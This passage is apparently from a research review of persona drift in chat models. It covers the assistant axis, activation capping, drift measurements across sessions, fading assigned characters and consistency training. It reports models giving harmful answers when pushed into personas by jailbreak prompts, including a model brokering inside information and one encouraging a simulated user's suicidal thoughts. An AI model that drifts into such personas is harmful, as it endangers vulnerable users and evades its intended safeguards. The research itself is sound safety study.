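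None of this shows that the persona changed, since a single open-minded character would also change its mind after a good argument. Geng and colleagues looked for a broader influence by removing the sentences most relevant to each survey question from the reading material. In this smaller test, Grok 4's answers shifted 90% of the time after it read the full conservative texts, and just as often with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than the specific information in it. But the ten most relevant sentences alone shifted Grok 4's answers 77% of the time, nearly as often as the full texts.

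### The assistant axis

A model's internal activity can track its character more directly than its stated opinions do. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and recorded the average activity for each role. The axis is the direction from the average of these roles to the default Assistant. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the Assistant's end, and roles such as ghost and bard lie near the other.

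Other models then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In conversations about coding and writing, the three models stayed close to the Assistant. They moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. Users typically caused drift by pressing the model to reflect on itself, asking it to describe experiences, or disclosing their own distress. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model close to the Assistant.

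The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers infer that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. If so, the position doesn't behave like the log odds between fixed personas, which add up over the whole text. However, messages within one conversation resemble each other. A message about grief usually follows others about grief, so the latest message would predict the model's position even if earlier ones had caused the drift.

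At least one example shows that the movement is reversible. A first message turned Qwen into a broker of inside information, and its activity moved far from the Assistant. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, which gradually brought it back. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had answered the earlier ones.

Models also tend to give more harmful answers when they are further from the Assistant. Across 2,750 opening exchanges in assigned roles, the correlation between this distance and the rate of harmful answers to the next question was 0.39 to 0.52. The role matters too. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

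#### Limiting the movement

The researchers also tested activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far along the axis. If $h$ is the activity at one layer, $v$ the axis and $\tau$ the lowest permitted value, the intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big).$$

Capping leaves the model's activity unchanged if it is far enough towards the Assistant, and otherwise pushes it back to a limit. In the test, the limit was set near the Assistant's typical value, and capping was applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona in order to get harmful answers. Performance on four tests of ability did not decline.

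The researchers also replayed long conversations with capping, keeping the user messages the same. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognised them as a sign of serious distress. In the mixture, capping resembles setting a minimum for the Assistant's log odds, which would rule out lock-in on a very different persona. But many harmful replies remained, so the capped direction doesn't capture everything that makes a persona harmful. None of the three models was a frontier system, and the users in the long conversations were simulated.

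### Drift that starts early and stays level

Asking the same question after different histories can separate the effect of a long history from that of the latest message. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI systems, mostly on code. They copied the context at various points, added an unrelated question to the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and discarded the copy after the model answered. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length.

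After the filler, a model typically replied that it had no preferences, whereas after a coding session it might choose Python and explain why. A judge model scored how closely each answer matched the default assistant's manner, from 0 to 3. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

In a comparison of 23 models on one long session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.3 points. Results for the newer models, added in September 2026, varied widely. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap, 1.20, although the earlier Opus 4.8 had a gap of only 0.04. The gap was 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Newer models are not consistently more stable, and models from the same company can differ greatly.

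The gap was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through the session, and then shrank slightly. When the start of one session was examined more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of 0.68 after a single step, while Sonnet 4.6 took about 25 steps to reach the same level. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the original. The models seem to respond quickly to the kind of text in the context and accumulate little further evidence after that.

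The drift also looks more like a change of manner than of character. Answers to questions like "Who are you?" hardly changed, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that an underlying persona shifted. When the researchers pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant along the assistant axis, its internal position recovered but its answers did not, so one measure of drift can change without the other.

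The size of the effect depends on the judge model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap over all sessions was 0.17 with one judge and −0.12 with another, though every judge's scores showed the same main models drifting more. In the comparison of 23 models, each model read a session that Claude had written, so the results don't show how far most of them would drift on their own text.

In other conversations, the persona drifts later. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports 449 sessions with an assistant for the care of older adults, in which about 10% of replies departed from its assigned role. In sessions about physical wellness, the rate rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38% about two thirds of the way through. In sessions about the user's past, it never exceeded 6%. Topics also change during a session, so a later peak alone doesn't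 show that earlier text had a growing effect.

### Assigned characters fade towards the default

Coding sessions start with the default assistant. If a developer assigns a different character at the start, a long conversation tends to weaken it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, and continued each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for practical help, such as with recipes and travel plans.

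As the dialogues went on, the models kept to their characters less and less, especially when they were helping with tasks. Their answers to a personality questionnaire became less like the character's profile and more like the answers of the same model with no assigned character. The characters at first complied with more harmful requests than the default assistant did, but this difference shrank. The dialogues all fitted easily into the context windows, so the opening instruction was still available to the models.

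*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a possible mechanism from earlier research, in which the opening instruction receives a smaller fraction of the network's attention as a conversation grows. If the default Assistant has a much larger prior weight, a moderate loss of attention to the instruction is enough to bring the Assistant back. Suppose the prior favours the Assistant over a pirate by 7 nats, and an instruction to be a pirate adds 10 nats in the pirate's favour. The pirate then has a share of 95%. If the instruction loses half its effect, the pirate's share falls to 12%.

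The fading is harder to explain with a mixture of fixed personas and an ideal reader. In the interviews, the in-character replies should have counted as further evidence for the character, yet the models still drifted. Training can slow the decline without stopping it. In *OSPD* (2026), a system trained for consistent characters scored 88.2 for consistency after 10 turns and 83.0 after 60. In 8% of the 60-turn dialogues, it invented biographical details that contradicted earlier ones.

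*Model vs. User* (2026) similarly found that models expressed their values strongly in the first turn and more mildly later, moving towards the values favoured in the user's messages. When instructed to express one value more strongly, two of three models had a high average for that value over the conversation, but only because they expressed it so strongly in the early turns.

### When more context makes a persona steadier

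Some studies find the opposite. *CAPE* (2025) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a personality test and varied how many of the earlier questions and answers stayed in the context. The model's answers became more stable as more pairs stayed in. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, tested five models with assigned personas and also found more consistency with more context. However, their longest conversations contained only two replies from the model, so the result is weak evidence about drift over dozens of turns.

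Both kinds of result can hold because they use different standards. Drift studies compare a model with its opening description, while *CAPE* looks at how stable a model's answers are when it can see its earlier ones. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that lines that depart from an assigned persona will generally be consistent with each other. A model that has drifted from a pirate to a polite helper can then stay a polite helper. Its own replies may support the new character as examples of a persona do, and a test of self-consistency would find it stable throughout.

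Training on the relevant kind of dialogue can also make the assigned character steadier. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and measured how accurately each speaker could be identified. Between early and late turns, this accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for models given only instructions and 0.080 for models fine-tuned on the speakers. Fine-tuned speakers may even become more recognisable as a meeting goes on, because the transcript increasingly resembles the dialogue in their training data.

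### A character without its beliefs

A model can keep to its character for a long time without treating the character's claims as true. Sturgeon and colleagues found that biographical facts in the context made Llama 3.3 70B answer as a historical figure but had little effect on an internal measure of truth. They also tested how firmly the model stood by a character's mistaken beliefs. They wrote one such belief, for example that light travels through an invisible aether, into the model's side of the conversation. They then told the model that many experts disagree and asked whether it was sure.

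After fine-tuning on 300 answers per character, the model identified as the character 98% of the time but defended only 14% of the character's false beliefs. It defended 65% of the true statements that the character would also have accepted, so it was not simply giving in to pressure. It often withdrew a false claim while continuing to speak as the character. The defence rate was even lower when the character came only from the context.

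More intensive training had a larger effect. One method trains the model on a written description of a character's worldview, then on descriptions of itself written in that character. After this training, the model defended 62% of the false beliefs. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which makes a model broadly misaligned, led it to defend 56% of a different set of false statements. On an internal scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, false beliefs moved up by 0.05 after ordinary character fine-tuning, 0.12 after the intensive method and 0.28 after the bad medical advice.

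The internal measure may partly track plausibility, and a statement's score correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model would defend it. The contexts contained at most 32 facts, so a very long conversation could have a deeper effect. Still, the results are a reason to read Geng and colleagues' figures cautiously, because their second measurement came immediately after the task, and a model that states a new position after a debate may withdraw it at the next challenge.

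### How deployed systems depart from the theorems

The convergence theorems apply to a reader with a fixed mixture who sees the whole text and takes every word into account. Deployed chatbots differ from this reader in several ways, some of which make the persona more likely to settle and others more likely to shift.

#### Post-training

Post-training gives the Assistant a dominant weight, but it may also teach responses that don't depend on the posterior, such as refusing a certain request whichever persona seems to be speaking. The model would then no longer be a mixture of personas.

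The effect of post-training on how much a model responds to persona cues also varies between models. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) varied whether a persona came from the USA or India, and measured the ratio of the country's effect when the persona also had a preference relevant to the question to its effect when the preference was irrelevant. Post-training lowered this ratio in Tülu, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, raised it in Qwen3.5, and had no clear effect in OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1. Sensitivity to persona evidence measured in one model is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity in another.

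#### Role labels

In a chat, special markers show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. After a user's message $u$, Bayes' rule multiplies persona $k$'s weight by $p_k(u\mid x)$, where $x$ is the conversation so far. If the personas write only the assistant's side and all give the user's message the same probability, this factor cancels from the odds, and only the assistant's own replies can change the personas' relative weights. A hostile user could then no longer supply contrary evidence directly and would have to ask questions that draw it out of the assistant.

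Real models respond strongly to the user's messages, as the results on the assistant axis show. One reason may be that in human writing, what people say to a character is evidence about the character. Few people ask a tax adviser to describe their inner life, so a character who is asked this is less likely to be a tax adviser. A user's message can also change the situation without changing the persona, or instruct the persona to behave differently. The labels reduce the user's influence only if the model has learned to treat labelled text differently, and the cancellation above is an ideal case.

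#### Repeated instructions

Developers can remind a model of its role during a conversation. Ding and colleagues inserted a short reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, followed by a request for a command with no commentary. For Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the effect lasted for at least 100 further messages. Stating the same instructions twice, at the start and just before the question, worked equally well. The high score is not surprising, because the reminder almost specifies the answer to a question about favourite programming languages. But unrelated exchanges in the same format, such as unit conversions, also raised the score to around 2, so part of the effect comes from any short, disciplined interruption.

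Repeating an instruction gives an ideal reader little new evidence, but it restores the instruction's influence on a model that gives old text less weight. In four Claude models, an identity reminder in a recent user message scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher than one in the developer's opening instructions. The opening instructions are also the oldest text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the user or developer label from that of recency.

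#### Truncated and summarised text

When the context window fills up, some systems drop the oldest text and others replace it with a summary. The finite-window argument about Nardo's waluigi depends on dropped text leaving no trace. But a summary can preserve a trace indefinitely, for instance by recording that the assistant once broke character. It can also keep a conclusion but lose the evidence that made it hard to reverse.

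In the coding sessions, summarising made almost no difference to drift. Across 169 summaries, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points. That would be expected if drift depends on the kind of text in the context, since a summary of a coding session is still about coding. Summarising may affect opinions more. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, when models did their own research, they kept mainly short excerpts and summaries, and their stated positions shifted less than after reading long texts (2% versus 14% for GPT-5). But the two tasks also differed in other ways, such as who chose the material.

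### Training a model to ignore persona evidence

Consistency training tries to reduce the influence of context by teaching a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the original. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One trains the model to answer the altered prompt with its own answer to the original. The other trains the model's internal activity to match on both prompts. Both versions made the model less susceptible to leading questions and jailbreak text.

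Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied the method to lists of biographical facts that are harmless one by one but together point to a particular person. They trained Gemma-3-27B on 200 examples to answer questions as it would without the facts, using only facts about Hitler. The training also included 200 ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's abilities. They then tested it with up to 32 facts about each of 44 personas, 43 of which had not appeared in training.

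Training on outputs stopped the model from identifying as any of the personas, whatever the number of facts, without changing its behaviour in benign cases. Matching the activity in the network's feed-forward layers also prevented this, but made the model less aligned in benign cases. Matching attention patterns partly prevented it, and matching the main stream of activity between layers gave inconsistent results.

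The researchers also tested 20-turn conversations in which the user rejected every answer. Without consistency training, the model's replies increasingly expressed distress. Training on outputs almost eliminated this, while all three methods that work on internal activity made it worse.

The success with personas could mean that training increased the Assistant's prior weight so much that 32 facts can't overcome it, or that training reduced the evidence each fact provides. In the first case, a longer list would eventually succeed. In the second, the list might have to be many times longer, or no list might be long enough. Tests with hundreds of facts could distinguish the two explanations.

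Making a model less sensitive to cues can also make it ignore useful ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had not learned which hints to trust. In training, the hints came before the answer options, and the effect was usually much smaller when they came after. If the same holds for personas, training on a block of facts at the start of a prompt may give less protection against evidence spread over a long conversation.

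A model that ignores persona evidence also can't pick up a harmless character that a user wants it to infer from examples. Gautam and colleagues also cite earlier research that found consistency training can reinforce misalignment already present in a model. The method trains the model to behave as it does without the added context, which makes that behaviour harder to change, whether good or bad.
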